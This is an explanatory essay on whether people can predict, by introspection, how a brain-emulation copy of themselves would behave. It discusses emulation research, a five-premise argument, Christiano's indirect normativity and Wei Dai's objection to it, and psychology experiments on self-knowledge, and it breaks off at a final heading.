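# Predicting a simulated copy of one's own brain by introspection, and where the prediction fails

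## What a brain emulation is and why people try to predict one

Whole brain emulation is a hypothetical technology for running a particular person's brain on a computer. Engineers would scan the brain finely enough to record its small parts and the connections between them, write a program that models each part, and run the program. If the model is good enough, it will respond to what it sees and hears the way that person would. The running model is an emulation; some writers say "upload" or "digital person". The person who was scanned is the original, and the emulation is the copy.

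Nobody has emulated a human brain, but people still argue about how emulated humans would behave. They often answer by asking what they themselves would do in the copy's place. Whether this method is at all reliable depends partly on what kind of thing the copy would be.

### Copying a mind without understanding it

The economist Robin Hanson gave an early description of brain emulation in *If Uploads Come First* (1994). In his scenario, neuroscientists learn to pick out small units of the brain (synapses, cells or clusters of cells), each with limited internal states and limited ways of affecting its neighbours. They work out a rule for how a unit's state changes with the signals it receives. Then they take a real brain apart, record every unit with its state and connections, and load the data into a computer. The rules can be slightly wrong. Because brains keep working through small disturbances,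 and because ordinary physics is finite and local, Hanson infers that some "good enough" model of the units should exist, though it may be hard to find. The emulation would then behave like the original brain in general, but not in every detail.

Hanson compares brain emulation to porting software, or moving a program to a new machine. A programmer can port a program without knowing how it works, as long as she understands the language it is written in. Here the language is neurons and synapses, and the program is the mind. A technician could copy a lawyer's brain without knowing how it stores contract law or why she dislikes her brother-in-law.

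Copying this way gives the technician a working copy of the lawyer but no theory of how she thinks. The files contain no readable description of what she will do when a client asks her to work through the night. Anyone can observe that once the copy is running, but someone deciding whether to make the copy needs another way to predict it.

Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) distinguish emulation from simulation in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*. A simulation produces the same outputs as its target by any means, while an emulation does so by reproducing the target's internal causes at a chosen level of detail, so that it "behaves like the original for the same underlying reasons". An emulation can still have low fidelity, meaning that its responses don't closely match those the original brain would give to the same inputs.

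### Chatbots, clones and future selves

Zanichelli and colleagues illustrate the difference with a language model trained on someone's diary. The model picks up the author's style and opinions, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it will most likely make up something plausible. An emulation would either retrieve the memory or report that it has none. A diary contains too little information to determine what its author's brain is like. Chatbots trained on a person's interview answers have the same problem, as do the language-model "twins" of real people that researchers have built, however well they do on familiar questions.

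Though both can be called copies, a biological clone is quite different from an emulation. A clone shares the original's genes but starts life as a baby, with none of the original's memories, and grows up differently. Genes also don't fully determine how a brain is wired. Zanichelli and colleagues note that genetically identical *C. elegans*, roundworms with only about 300 neurons, differ in some of their synapses. An emulation would start from the adult brain, with its habits and resentments, and would presumably remember arriving for the scan.

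One's future self is a closer comparison, but the copy's circumstances may change much more. A person predicting what they will do next year can expect to have mostly the same body, job and friends. The copy may have none of these. It may also run at a different speed, and the original may still be living in the house that the copy remembers as home. Hanson points out that the two minds are identical only at the moment of creation. Different experiences or chance then make them increasingly different, a process called divergence.

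### How far emulation had got by late 2026

The most complete work is on the fruit fly. Researchers now have connectomes, or maps of neurons and the synapses between them, covering the whole brain and nerve cord of a female and a male. Januszewski and Jain (2026), in *A connectomics milestone*, report that the male map contains over 166,000 neurons and 125 million connections.

Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026), in *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, turned the female map into a running network of 172,433 simulated cells. Every cell adds up its inputs and fires by the same simple rule, with settings taken from an earlier model and left untuned. They put the network in a simulated body and placed it in arenas with walls and odour sources. The fly reached 95% of the sources. When they shuffled which neurons connected to which, keeping the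 number and sign of each neuron's connections, it reached 18%, so the particular wiring matters, not just the number of connections.

It is harder to say how much of the behaviour the wiring produces. A hand-written rule outside the network computes the turn toward a smell, and the network supplies one number to that rule, roughly how attractive the smell is. When the researchers removed the mushroom body, the region that produces the number, the simulated fly stopped reaching the smell sources. It reached all of them again after they typed in a constant for the missing number. This shows something about what the mushroom body contributes, but the simulation is far from a fly's whole mind running on its own.

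The wiring map also omits electrical synapses, so the neuron that triggers the fly's escape jump could not drive its target until Minnick and colleagues added a connection by hand. The model has no neuromodulators either, the chemicals that change how a circuit responds when an animal is hungry or aroused, for example. Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) describes a simulated fly that walks to food, grooms itself and eats. Its walking comes from controllers trained to imitate real flies, and it largely lacks internal state, learning and hormonal change. Leaving out internal state is especially a problem for predicting a person's choices, because people decide differently when they are tired, frightened or in love.

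Minnick and colleagues checked their network against published experiments on other flies. Those tests can show whether the model behaves like a fly, but not whether it behaves like the particular fly whose brain was imaged. With a copy of a person, one would want to know whether it behaves like that particular person.

Work on zebrafish comes closer to an individual brain. For Janelia's *Fish Fire&Wire*, a project with Harvard and Google, researchers recorded a young fish's brain activity while it behaved and then mapped the wiring of the same brain. *A connectomic resource for neural cataloguing and circuit dissection* (Petkova, Herrera et al., 2025) describes another larva, with more than 180,000 cell bodies traced. As of September 2026, there was still no fully proofread map of the fish brain. *A Sensing Whole Brain Zebrafish Foundation Model for Neuron Dynamics and Behavior* (Fatehmanesh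 Vegas, Gornet et al., 2025) describes a network trained on recordings to forecast which neurons will fire. It did well on a fish that was not in its training data. Because the network learned patterns from the recordings and was not built from the wiring, it is a simulation by the definition above.

Models of the mouse brain now cover much more tissue than researchers have mapped in detail. Dueweke (2025), writing for the Allen Institute, reports a supercomputer model of the whole mouse cortex with almost ten million neurons and 26 billion synapses. According to GeekWire, the researchers built it from the institute's reference databases rather than from a scan of one mouse, so it isn't a copy of any particular mouse's brain. The largest densely mapped piece of mouse brain that Zanichelli and colleagues could list was a cubic millimetre.

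The largest human sample is also about a cubic millimetre, less than a millionth of the brain, and people had fully checked only 104 of its roughly 16,000 cells. Headlines about a simulated human brain can mislead. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* describes a 2024 project at Fudan University in China that simulated 86 billion neurons, the number in a human brain, at 1/120th of normal speed. The team extrapolated the wiring from an MRI scan of one author's brain. Such a scan is far too coarse to show a single cell, so the connections are educated guesses. Januszewski and Jain say that modelling the human brain "remains out of reach".

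The roundworm shows that more scanning alone won't close the gap. Scientists have had a wiring diagram of its 300 or so neurons since 1986, but nobody has yet emulated its brain activity, the doctoral researcher Davy Deng says in the McGovern Institute's *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?* In one experiment that Zanichelli and colleagues describe, signals between 23,433 pairs of worm neurons often differed from what the wiring predicts, because some signalling happens outside the synapses. Kording, Arkhipov and colleagues (2026), in *Compiling molecular ultrastructure into neural dynamics*, add that two synapses can look alike and behave differently. They propose training a program to infer a synapse's behaviour from its structure and molecules, but this requires large sets of tissue that has been both imaged and tested, and those sets don't exist yet.

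Forecasts of when this will change vary a lot. *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026) calls a coarse model of the whole mouse brain feasible within five years. The McGovern Institute page puts the mouse wiring map alone 10 to 15 years away, while the Asimov Press essay describes a path to that map in about five years and calls a human emulation plausible within the next few decades. Nobody knows which biological details a faithful copy needs.

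### Why anyone wants a forecast

People have practical reasons to predict how an emulation would behave. An employer who pays for a copy of a contract lawyer needs to know whether it will do contract law. A person who makes several copies of themselves needs to know whether they will cooperate, since Hanson can imagine some families of copies being very loyal and others fighting constantly. Someone who wants a copy for a single afternoon's task should ask whether it will accept being switched off in the evening. Sanity is another concern, because Hanson expects an emulation without some connection to the world to lose it. Cold Takes' *Digital People FAQ*, by Holden Karnofsky, predicts that emulated people would come to dominate politics and war through their numbers and speed, so it also matters how they would treat everyone else.

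All of these are questions about dispositions, which are standing tendencies to act in a certain way in a certain kind of situation, like losing one's temper when interrupted or giving in when a friend begs. The copy is supposed to inherit the original's dispositions, and the original seems to have an easy way to learn what they are through introspection. Introspection means finding out about one's own mind from the inside, without observing one's behaviour or asking others. For example, when asked whether a digital copy of him would call itself conscious, Karnofsky answers that it would insist that it was, just as he would.

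### Two questions to set aside

That example is related to a much older argument about whether the copy would be conscious. In *Mind Uploading*, Chalmers (2014) separates this question from whether the copy would be the same person as the original. He thinks a good enough emulation would be conscious, but he is unsure about identity. We can ask what the copy would do without settling either question.

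Chalmers imagines replacing a brain's neurons one at a time with devices that give the same output for every input. Since each device does what its neuron did, the person goes on talking and acting as before, and if they used to say they were conscious, they still say it. One philosopher may think that experience survives the replacement and another that it fades, but both will predict the same words and actions. Hanson makes the same point about a finished emulation, which has to act as if it feels because it has to act like the original.

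A brain and its emulation would behave differently only if consciousness affects neurons in some way that no program could reproduce. That difference would appear as poor fidelity in the emulation. Chalmers explicitly assumes that consciousness has no such effect, because an exact functional copy is possible only if a computer can compute what the brain's parts do.

Chalmers calls the original, who keeps the old body, BioDave, and the copy, who wakes up in the computer, DigiDave. People who disagree about whether DigiDave is Dave can still agree about what DigiDave will say when BioDave asks him for the password to Dave's bank account.

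If DigiDave thinks he is Dave, he may feel that the money is his and that Dave's promises bind him, whereas he may not if he thinks he is a duplicate with Dave's memories. Anyone predicting his behavior has to take these beliefs into account, but doesn't need to know whether they are true.

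## The argument from "what I would do" to "what my copy would do"

The contract lawyer's firm wants to run a copy of her, and a partner asks her whether the copy will work through the night if a client demands it. She thinks for a few seconds and says it will complain and then do it, because that's what she would do.

To answer, she first predicts her own behaviour in a described situation, which is called self-prediction. She then infers "my copy would do it" from "I would do it", which is called projection to the copy. The projection relies on several assumptions, and each can fail separately. It hardly feels like a step because the copy is supposed to have her mind.

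### The five premises

Written out in full, the argument looks like this:

1. The copy has my dispositions at the moment of its creation.
2. My answer to "what would I do in situation S?" is what I would in fact do.
3. The S I imagine is the S the copy faces, as the copy experiences it.
4. The dispositions last for the period in question.
5. Making the prediction does not change the behaviour it is about.

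If all five hold and my answer is "X", my copy will do X in S.

Whether Premise 1 is true depends on the engineers. The copy doesn't have to be perfect, because only the dispositions that bear on the question matter. A copy that had lost the lawyer's ear for music could still handle a client exactly as she does. But a small error in simulating fear or fatigue might change the copy's answer to this client, even if it left most of her personality intact.

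Premise 2 is about the lawyer alone, and it would be just as doubtful without emulation. She may believe she would work through the night because she often did at 28, without noticing that she has found an excuse not to every time since. Psychologists can test this premise on living people by asking them to predict what they will do and then observing what they do.

The last words of premise 3 matter because the partner's description of the situation mentions only a client, a deadline and a night. The lawyer fills in the rest from her own life, so she pictures sore eyes, cold noodles and a taxi home at five. Her copy may have no eyes and no home, and it may know that the firm could start a second copy if it refuses. Both situations fit the partner's description, but she has made a forecast about only one of them.

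Premise 4 concerns the copy's behavior over time, since the copy might work through its first night but refuse in its tenth year. Divergence doesn't by itself make the premise false, because two people can accumulate different memories and both still tend to give in to clients. The premise fails if the relevant disposition changes, for example through value drift, a gradual change in what a mind cares about that it might not have approved of beforehand.

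As for premise 5, suppose the lawyer gives the partner her answer on Monday and has her brain scanned on Tuesday. The copy wakes up remembering that she said yes, and it may feel bound by her answer or resent being volunteered. It is easier to keep premise 5 separate from premise 3, because if this memory were part of S, the lawyer would have to know her answer already in order to picture the situation she is answering about.

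The word "would" also complicates the argument, because a disposition is a tendency. The lawyer may say yes to such requests seven times in ten. In that case there may be no single thing that she "would in fact do", and two perfect copies of her could answer differently on the same night because of a tiny difference in what they had just been thinking about. The most she can honestly predict is that she would probably say yes, so she can conclude by projection only that her copy probably would too.

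### Predicting a friend, a future self and a copy

People forecast behaviour all the time without any emulations, so it is worth comparing what the familiar cases require.

| What the predictor needs | A friend | One's future self | One's copy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The same dispositions | Not needed, if the predictor knows how the friend differs | Guaranteed at the start | Depends on the scan and the model |
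| Knowledge of those dispositions | Mostly from watching the friend | From introspection and memory | From introspection and memory |
| A correct picture of the situation | The friend can describe it | Usually close to present life | May be unlike anything in the original's life |
| Dispositions that last | The predictor can keep watching for change | People have some experience of how they change | Nobody has any experience of it |
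| No effect from the prediction | Easy, if the friend never hears it | Hard, because a prediction can turn into a plan | Hard, if the copy remembers it |

Someone can predict a friend's behavior without introspection. The lawyer doesn't have to imagine being her brother-in-law to know that he will arrive late on Sunday, because he always does. She has no such record for a copy that has never run.

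But the difference between predicting oneself and predicting others may be smaller than it seems. The essay *humans interpreting humans* argues that people's models of each other and of themselves are all very similar. If so, much of what the lawyer says about her copy is what any colleague would have said about it, or about almost anyone: it will want to be thanked, and it will be annoyed if the client turns out not to have needed the work. The rest comes from what only she knows, such as that she is afraid of this client.

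General knowledge of people also lets us forecast what strangers' copies would want, without introspection. *Alignment as uploading with more steps* hypothesizes that a typical emulation cares "at least a little bit" about its original. If so, a copy of a randomly chosen, psychologically normal person would very probably want that person to survive. This forecast assumes that the copy has ordinary human dispositions and keeps them, and that its circumstances don't give it a strong reason to want the original gone.

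When the prediction is about a future self, premise 1 needs no argument, and the predictor has some control over the outcome. If the lawyer predicts that she will leave work at six next Tuesday, she can put it in her diary and tell her husband to expect her. She also finds out on Tuesday whether she was right. She has had this kind of feedback about herself since childhood, but never about a copy.

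Once a copy existed, the firm could save its state, run it from that state in the same situation a hundred times, and count how often it agreed to work. No one can test a friend or their own future self this way. The results would show how the copy behaves in that situation, but they would come too late to help the firm decide whether to make it.

### An emulated person as the definition of a goal

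*A formalization of indirect normativity* (Christiano, 2012) bases a proposed goal for a powerful AI on a forecast of this kind. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, wanted a goal that could be written down exactly, but nobody knows how to write human values as a formula. Indirect normativity, a term he takes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, means pointing to the values without listing them, for example by referring to what a rational agent would value under idealised conditions (*Indirect normativity*, Effective Altruism Forum topic page).

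Christiano offers his version as the first precise goal he knew of that doesn't obviously lead to terrible consequences if a machine pursues it without restrictions. He doesn't regard it as an adequate solution to the problem of controlling AI.

H is the simplest mathematical model that accounts for the data researchers collect on one person's brain. The definition specifies H even if nobody has found it, just as "the shortest route through these 500 towns" specifies a route that nobody has worked out yet. If the researchers record only what the person saw and did, the simplest model that fits might be a simulation rather than an emulation, and it might then act quite unlike the person in new circumstances.

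T is an idealised computer with unlimited memory and running time, such as a Turing machine. Like H, it is a purely mathematical object. The definition connects the two so that T runs whatever program H enters and H sees the result.

H then thinks about what would be good, for as long as it takes. It can use T to test ideas, simulate whole worlds or create company for itself. When it has finished, it enters a number, U, and the real-world machine's goal is to make U as high as possible.

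A machine can influence U, even though U is the output of a hypothetical calculation, because H can use T to model the outside world with the machine in it, look at what the machine does there, and choose U accordingly. If the machine behaves well in the real world, it also behaves well in an accurate model of that world, so U is high.

The machine could never run this calculation, because T has no limits and every real computer does. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* (2023) compares U to the number of primes below N = 2^(2^100), which is easy to define and very hard to compute exactly. People can still know things about such a number without counting the primes. By the prime number theorem, about one in every ln N whole numbers up to N is prime, and ln N is 2^100 × 0.693, or roughly 9 × 10^29, so primes are extremely rare in that range.

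Christiano hopes that a machine could know things about U in a similar way. Nobody can work out exactly what H would decide, but it would be very surprising if H gave a high score to a world in which the machine tortures people. He argues that if the machine can carry out any reasoning that we can, it will reach the same conclusion and avoid torture. It needs to understand the definition roughly, but it doesn't need to know the exact value of U.

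There is no theorem about H like the one about primes. A reader who agrees about torture has probably thought something like "I wouldn't want that, and more thinking wouldn't make me want it." The reader is predicting their own response and then projecting it onto H. This relies on the same premises as the lawyer's forecast, but they are much harder to satisfy here, because H wakes up alone with an infinitely powerful computer and its dispositions have to last through what may be centuries of thought. Critics doubted that a person would stay sane or keep their values for that long. Christiano answered some of these doubts and later designed a version that relies on people in more ordinary surroundings.

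The argument would depend less on premise 4 if the goal were only to guide the machine's decisions rather than to settle the whole future. *Indirect decision theory* discusses judging an action by how good a person would think it after an idealised process of reflection. To guide the machine's decisions, that judgement only has to be as wise as the machine, because if the machine can't predict that people will like some distant consequence of an action, it can't act on that fact anyway. The person might then need much less time to reflect, and so would have less time to change.

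*Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* raises a different difficulty, which is deciding what to include in H. Its author is less charitable and thinks less clearly when hungry, which seems a good reason to leave hunger out. But people's ability to suffer, including from hunger, may be part of why they care about others. Engineers could include hunger and let H make decisions only after meals. The author also thinks best while walking or lying face down on a couch, so H may need to be able to do both. Each of these choices could change what H finally decides, and a person who asks "what would I conclude?" usually hasn't considered which ones the engineers will make.

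### Wei Dai's objection

Wei Dai, a computer engineer, objected to the step from "we can reason about U" to "the machine can reason about U". When we predict what H would decide, we use our model of ourselves and hardly use the definition of H. H is a person, as we are, so we can consult our own reactions to torture. The machine may have no such self-model. It has a large file of brain data and an instruction to find the simplest model that fits.

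Wei Dai sharpened the point by changing the definition so that the programmers give the machine only a cryptographic hash of the brain data. A hash is a short string that anyone can compute from a file, but nobody can feasibly recover the file from it. Suppose the hash is long enough that no other file is likely to match. The new definition searches all possible files until it finds the one with that hash, then continues as before, so H and U are the same as under the old definition.

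We can still say that torture is probably bad according to U, because we know whose brain the data came from. A machine that can't break the hash can't derive this from the definition. Our confidence must therefore come from something outside the definition, and Wei Dai concludes that we can't safely assume the machine can do all the reasoning we can.

Christiano's essay has a fallback for a machine that can't do the reasoning itself. If the machine can recognise that humans are good at predicting other humans, it can borrow their models or ask them. Wei Dai replies that the machine would need a usable model of a human before it could borrow a human's models. He finds it implausible that it could form one from raw brain data, even with roughly a hundred times the computing power an emulation needs. He also doesn't see how asking would work, since we don't know how to define "torture" formally.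 Christiano later listed this as a basic concern about the 2012 version.

Wei Dai considered a machine that starts from a formula and has little information about people. Current language models learn from an enormous amount of human writing and can easily report that people object to torture. The objection is less pressing for a machine trained this way, although it would still have to connect what it has learned about people with the H in its goal.

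The exchange also explains why the lawyer can make a forecast about her copy. She has a working brain of the same kind and can try the question on herself. She couldn't read the file containing her scanned brain any better than the machine could.

### What a copy would say about being conscious

Karnofsky's forecast that a digital copy of him would insist it was conscious is a much easier case. He imagines a copy that reacts to every situation as he would. The copy says it is conscious, and still insists on this when he asks again after explaining and proving that it is a simulation. He reasons that he would insist too if somebody showed him that he was running on a computer, and he notes that nothing he has observed so far rules out that possibility.

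This prediction of what the copy will say is about as safe as projection gets. Karnofsky stipulates premise 1 in his description of the copy. Premise 2 is hard to doubt, because he firmly believes that he is conscious and says so when asked. A philosopher who thinks consciousness is an illusion should expect their copy to say that instead. Premise 3 is the most likely to fail, since learning that one is a simulation would be a shock, but Karnofsky includes that shock in the situation he imagines. Premise 4 hardly matters, because the conversation lasts only a few minutes. The copy would presumably give the same answer even if Karnofsky had never predicted it.

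Its answer tells a listener very little about whether it has experiences. Suppose you think there is a 60 percent chance that the copy is conscious. If it is, you expect it to say so with 99 percent probability. If it isn't, you also expect it to say so with 99 percent probability, because it has Karnofsky's dispositions either way. By Bayes' rule, the probability that it is conscious after you hear it say so is

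(0.60 × 0.99) / (0.60 × 0.99 + 0.40 × 0.99) = 0.60.

You are back where you started. The forecast never mentioned experience, so it can't count for or against it when it comes true.

Karnofsky wants to go further, so he asks what rational basis he could have for thinking the conclusion wrong if a reasoning process just like his, with access to all the same facts, concludes that the copy is conscious. This is a better argument than taking the copy's word for it. A recording of Karnofsky would also say that it was conscious, but it wouldn't have reasoned its way to that answer. The copy uses the same reasoning as he does, so if that reasoning can lead the copy to a false conclusion, he has to explain why he trusts it in himself.

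A critic can dispute the words "all the same facts". On this view, when Karnofsky burns his hand, the pain itself is part of his evidence that he is conscious. The two sides disagree about whether the copy has any such evidence, so Karnofsky can't assume that it does. The dispute about experience therefore depends on his separate argument from replacing neurons one at a time, which is much like Chalmers'.

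### How the doubts add up

Karnofsky's question is unusual in that every premise looks safe. More often a person will have some doubt about each. Suppose the lawyer gives each premise a 90 percent chance of holding, and suppose that whether one holds has no bearing on the others. The chance that all five hold is then

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.59.

She was fairly confident of every step, but the whole argument has only a 59 percent chance of being sound. Nobody has measured these probabilities for a real copy, so the figure only illustrates how quickly small doubts build up.

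The assumption of independence is doubtful. If the engineers leave out tiredness, the copy lacks some of the lawyer's dispositions, its night at work feels different from the one she pictured, and a mind that never gets tired may change in ways she can't foresee. That one decision weakens premises 1, 3 and 4. When premises tend to fail together, all five hold more often than they would if they failed independently. If they always failed together, all five would hold 90 percent of the time.

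Making one premise more likely to hold can also make another less likely to hold. A crude copy might have forgotten the lawyer's forecast, and then the forecast couldn't influence it. A very accurate copy shares her dispositions but also remembers what she told the partner, so improving the copy makes premise 1 more likely to hold and premise 5 more likely to fail. In the worst case, no two premises ever fail on the same occasion, so their 10 percent failure rates add up and all five hold only half the time. If the lawyer knows nothing about how the premises are related, she can only conclude that the chance of all five holding is between 50 and 90 percent.

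Her forecast can also come true when a premise fails. If r is the chance that it comes true in that case, then under independence its total chance of coming true is 0.59 + 0.41 × r. For a yes-or-no question on which a failed premise leaves her no better than a coin toss, r is 0.5 and the total is about 80 percent. If nearly anyone would act the same way, r might be 0.95, which brings the total to 98 percent. Karnofsky's forecast would therefore probably come true even with a mediocre scan, because a copy with a somewhat different personality would also say that it was conscious. But if the lawyer overestimates her own courage, an accurate copy will tend to do the opposite of what she says, and with r at 0.1 the total is only 63 percent.

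Two errors can also cancel out. Suppose the lawyer overestimates her stamina and would actually go home at two in the morning. Her copy doesn't get tired, so it works until dawn, as she predicted. The partners may take this as a sign that she knows herself well. But it gives them no more reason to trust her prediction about whether the copy would help hide a partner's mistake, where stamina makes no difference.

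## How a person answers the question "what would I do?"

The lawyer took only a few seconds to tell the partner that she would complain and then work through the night. How reliable her answer is depends on how she reached it. She may have imagined the client's call and noticed herself giving in, or remembered that she tends to give in. Or she may have asked herself whether the job was worth a night's sleep and concluded that it was, in which case she was making a decision rather than observing herself.

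People often mix these ways of answering and can't easily tell which they have used. But each fails differently and gives us different information about a copy.

### Trying the situation out in imagination

In the 1980s the philosophers Robert Gordon, Jane Heal and Alvin Goldman proposed that people predict each other largely by using their own minds as models. This idea is called simulation theory, and the simulation happens in a person's head, not on a computer. Stich and Nichols (1992), in *Folk Psychology*, explain the theory before attacking it. They compare it to predicting how a new plane will fly by putting a model of it in a wind tunnel, rather than by calculating from aerodynamic theory.

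Normally, a person's decision-making system takes in her beliefs and desires, produces a decision, and passes it to the systems that control her movements. To predict what she would do if there were a burglar in the basement, she takes the decision-making system "off-line", disconnecting it from the systems that control her movements, and feeds it the pretend belief that there is a burglar. It then produces a decision in the usual way, such as to go downstairs with a poker. Because the system is disconnected, she doesn't act on the decision, but she now expects that she would. Most of this may be unconscious, so that she is aware only of the answer.

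She can predict someone else the same way if she first substitutes that person's beliefs and desires for her own. This works only if her decision-making system resembles theirs and the pretend inputs resemble their real ones. Either condition can fail with a stranger. A copy fresh from an accurate scan is the most favourable target apart from herself. Its decision-making system is as similar to hers as possible, so she only has to get the inputs right.

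She doesn't have to understand herself, either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as Mental Simulation* says that a simulator needs no general information about what makes people tick: "We just do the ticking for them." A good model plane shakes at the speed at which the real plane would, even if nobody knows why. If the lawyer has an odd weakness for clients who apologise, her off-line system and her copy should both have it too.

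Sometimes she doesn't need to pretend. If the partner wants to know whether the copy will spot the flaw in a particular contract, he can hand her the contract and see whether she spots it. Stich and Nichols (1997), in *Cognitive Penetrability, Rationality and Restricted Simulation*, call this actual-situation simulation and accept that it clearly happens. They consider simulation that relies on pretence much more doubtful, but she has to use it to predict how the copy will react to being a copy, because the partner can't give her that experience.

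The encyclopedia article *Simulation Theory* describes an objection by the philosopher Daniel Dennett. Someone can make believe that he is a suspension bridge and wonder what he will do when the wind blows, but his answer will come from what he knows about bridges, because his mind doesn't work like one. The objection is weaker when one person imagines being another, because both have human minds. A copy falls between these cases. The lawyer can use her own reactions to clients when she imagines the copy talking to one, but imagining it being paused for a year and restarted is closer to imagining being a bridge, because she has to rely more on what she knows about copies.

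### Consulting what one knows about oneself

The lawyer could also answer from a theory of herself. She gave in to this client last March, she thinks of herself as conscientious, and lawyers generally do what rich clients ask. She can use the theory without being able to state it, just as most people speak their own language without being able to state its grammar.

Stich and Nichols think that people predict behaviour mainly from a theory, and they propose a test. If human decision-making has a quirk that most people don't know about, someone who predicts by simulation should still get the right answer, because the system she is running has the quirk, while someone who uses a theory that omits the quirk will get it wrong. So behaviour that surprises nearly everybody is evidence that people use a theory.

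One example comes from an experiment by the psychologist Ellen Langer. People bought $1 tickets for an office lottery. The seller handed some buyers a ticket and let others choose one. On the morning of the draw, the seller tried to buy the tickets back. People who had been given no choice asked for $1.96 on average, while people who had chosen their own tickets asked for $8.67. Stich asked large undergraduate classes what they would do in each position, and almost nobody predicted anything like this.

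In another of their examples, experimenters persuade a participant that she is very good at telling real suicide notes from fake ones, then show her that the evidence was phony. Most people expect that they would then drop the belief, but participants tend to keep it. Onlookers who watch both the deception and the explanation go on believing it even more strongly.

If one of Stich's students had a copy, the copy would presumably overvalue a ticket it had chosen, as other people do. The student would predict that it wouldn't. Her prediction would fail, even with an accurate scan, because she was wrong about herself. Questioning the copy beforehand wouldn't expose the mistake, because the copy would have inherited her theory along with the quirk and would make the same wrong prediction.

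Defenders of simulation can reply that the students ran a working system on poor inputs, since they had no tickets, hadn't chosen any, and didn't much want to win. A later experiment tried to address this by giving the predictors all the details of the situation, but they still failed to predict the effect that actual ticket holders showed. However, another team's attempts to repeat the lottery experiment gave surprising results, which suggest that the outcome depends on more than whether people chose their tickets. Being told a detail is also not the same as feeling its influence, so a defender can always say that some input was missing.

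The student gives the wrong answer about her copy whether her theory or her inputs are at fault. The distinction matters mainly because the remedies differ. She should buy a lottery ticket and see how it feels if her inputs are at fault, but read some psychology or ask her sister if the problem is her theory.

In *Rethinking the Simulation Theory*, Gordon (2025) still favours the view that people understand each other by simulation rather than by using an implicit body of knowledge. By 1997, Stich and Nichols had stopped asking which account is right, because philosophers were using the word "simulation" for too many different processes. People probably use both methods, in a mixture that depends on the question.

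How a person answers may also depend on whom the question is about. Stich and Nichols describe an experiment in which a child and another person saw that a container held only one kind of sweet. An experimenter then moved a sweet into an opaque bag and told them so. Four-year-olds who hadn't seen the sweet move could work out what was in the bag, but most denied that the other person could know this in the same way. They were using one method for themselves and another for somebody else. Adults don't make this mistake, but the lawyer may still imagine a phone call when the partner asks "what would you do?" and think about computers when he asks "what would the copy do?"

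### Explaining a choice that one has already made

Some of the best-known evidence against introspection comes from people explaining choices they have already made. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reported an experiment in which shoppers judged the quality of four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. Shoppers chose the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most, and when asked why, they cited qualities such as the knit. Stich and Nichols report that virtually all of them denied that position had influenced them, usually sounding annoyed or worried about the experimenter's sanity.

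In another of Nisbett and Wilson's experiments, people memorised pairs of words before answering questions. Some learned "ocean-moon" and later had to name a detergent, with Tide as the target answer. Across eight such tests, memorising the related words raised the frequency of target answers from 10 to 20 percent. People explained that Tide was the best-known brand, or that their mothers used it. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain their own behaviour from common ideas about what causes such behaviour. People are then using their theory of themselves to explain a past action instead of predicting a future one. Nisbett and Wilson also noted that outsiders who only hear about an experiment tend to offer the same explanations.

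In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and their colleagues showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to point to the more attractive face in each pair. The experimenter then handed over the chosen photograph and asked for the reasons. On three of the 15 trials, he used sleight of hand to hand over the rejected one. Participants noticed the swap at the time on only 13 percent of these trials, and on no more than 26 percent even counting everyone who later claimed to have suspected something. On the rest, they explained a choice they hadn't made. Some gave reasons that fitted only the wrong face, such as liking a woman's earrings when the woman they had chosen wore none. The researchers call this choice blindness. In 2010, they ran a similar experiment with 180 supermarket shoppers who tasted jams or smelled teas, and no more than a third of the swaps were detected.

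People who are this bad at explaining their choices may still be good at forecasting them, because a forecast only requires knowing what they will choose, not why. A man who always orders the fish can correctly predict that he will order it tonight, even if he thinks he does it for his health when really he picks whatever is at the top of the menu. Simulation would also give him the right answer without giving him a reason. Nobody in the stocking or photograph experiments made a forecast, so the results don't measure how well people predict their own choices.

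The man's mistake will lead him to a wrong prediction when a new restaurant puts the fish at the bottom of the menu. His past choices don't cover that case, so he needs to know the true cause. The experiments are therefore more worrying for someone predicting a copy than for someone predicting their own behavior next Tuesday. The copy's circumstances may differ from the original's in many ways, and the original has to judge which differences matter.

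False explanations can also affect later choices. In a follow-up to the photograph experiment, people who had received the wrong face were more likely to pick that face when they chose again. If one of them were scanned soon afterward, the copy would inherit both a preference that the experimenter's sleight of hand had helped create and a false memory of where it came from.

### When the answer is a decision

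If the partner asks the lawyer whether she believes the client's deadline is real, she will think about the client, not about her own mind. She finds out what she believes by working out what is true. Similarly, if he asks whether she would work through the night, she may think about the fee and the next morning's meetings until she decides, and then report her decision as if she had looked up an existing answer.

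In *Prediction and Decision*, Hieronymi (2026) distinguishes predicting from deciding by the question each answers. You might predict that you will lose a match because your opponent is better, or you might decide to lose it to save your strength. In both cases you expect to lose, but you base the prediction on evidence that you will lose and the decision on reasons for losing. Anyone can ask *whether* you or any other player will lose, but only you can ask *whether to* lose your match, because you settle that question only by making up your own mind.

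The partner has asked the lawyer whether her copy will work through the night. If she answers by deciding whether to do so herself, she has answered a different question, and she needs a reason to think the copy will decide the same way. She has one, because a good copy will weigh the same considerations with the same mind. Deciding can even work better than applying a theory drawn from her past. The theory may not cover a client who wants help hiding a partner's mistake, but she can still think about whether she ought to help.

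A person who thinks about what she has most reason to do finds out how she would act if she acted on her reasons, which may not be how she would actually act. Hieronymi discusses the familiar case of Professor Procrastinate, who has strong reasons to write a review but knows that he won't. If a journal asks him what his copy would do and he answers by weighing the reasons for writing the review, he will say that the copy would write it. He would make a better prediction by looking at how many reviews he has failed to write.

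The partner can partly check for this by asking the lawyer how she knows. "The client pays us well" is a reason to work, while "I've said yes to him every time so far" is evidence that she will. If she gives only reasons to work, her answer is probably a decision.

Such a decision can affect the copy only if she makes it before the scan. The copy then wakes up with the intention already formed, but it could still act differently at midnight. Hieronymi mentions Jean-Paul Sartre's gambler, who tries to treat his decision as something that will settle the future without further effort from him. The copy, too, would have to maintain its resolution. If she decides after the scan, the copy contains no trace of the decision and can't be bound by it. Her decision is still evidence about what the copy will do, much as one twin can learn whether a coat would fit the other by trying it on.

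### Putting a number on a choice while making it

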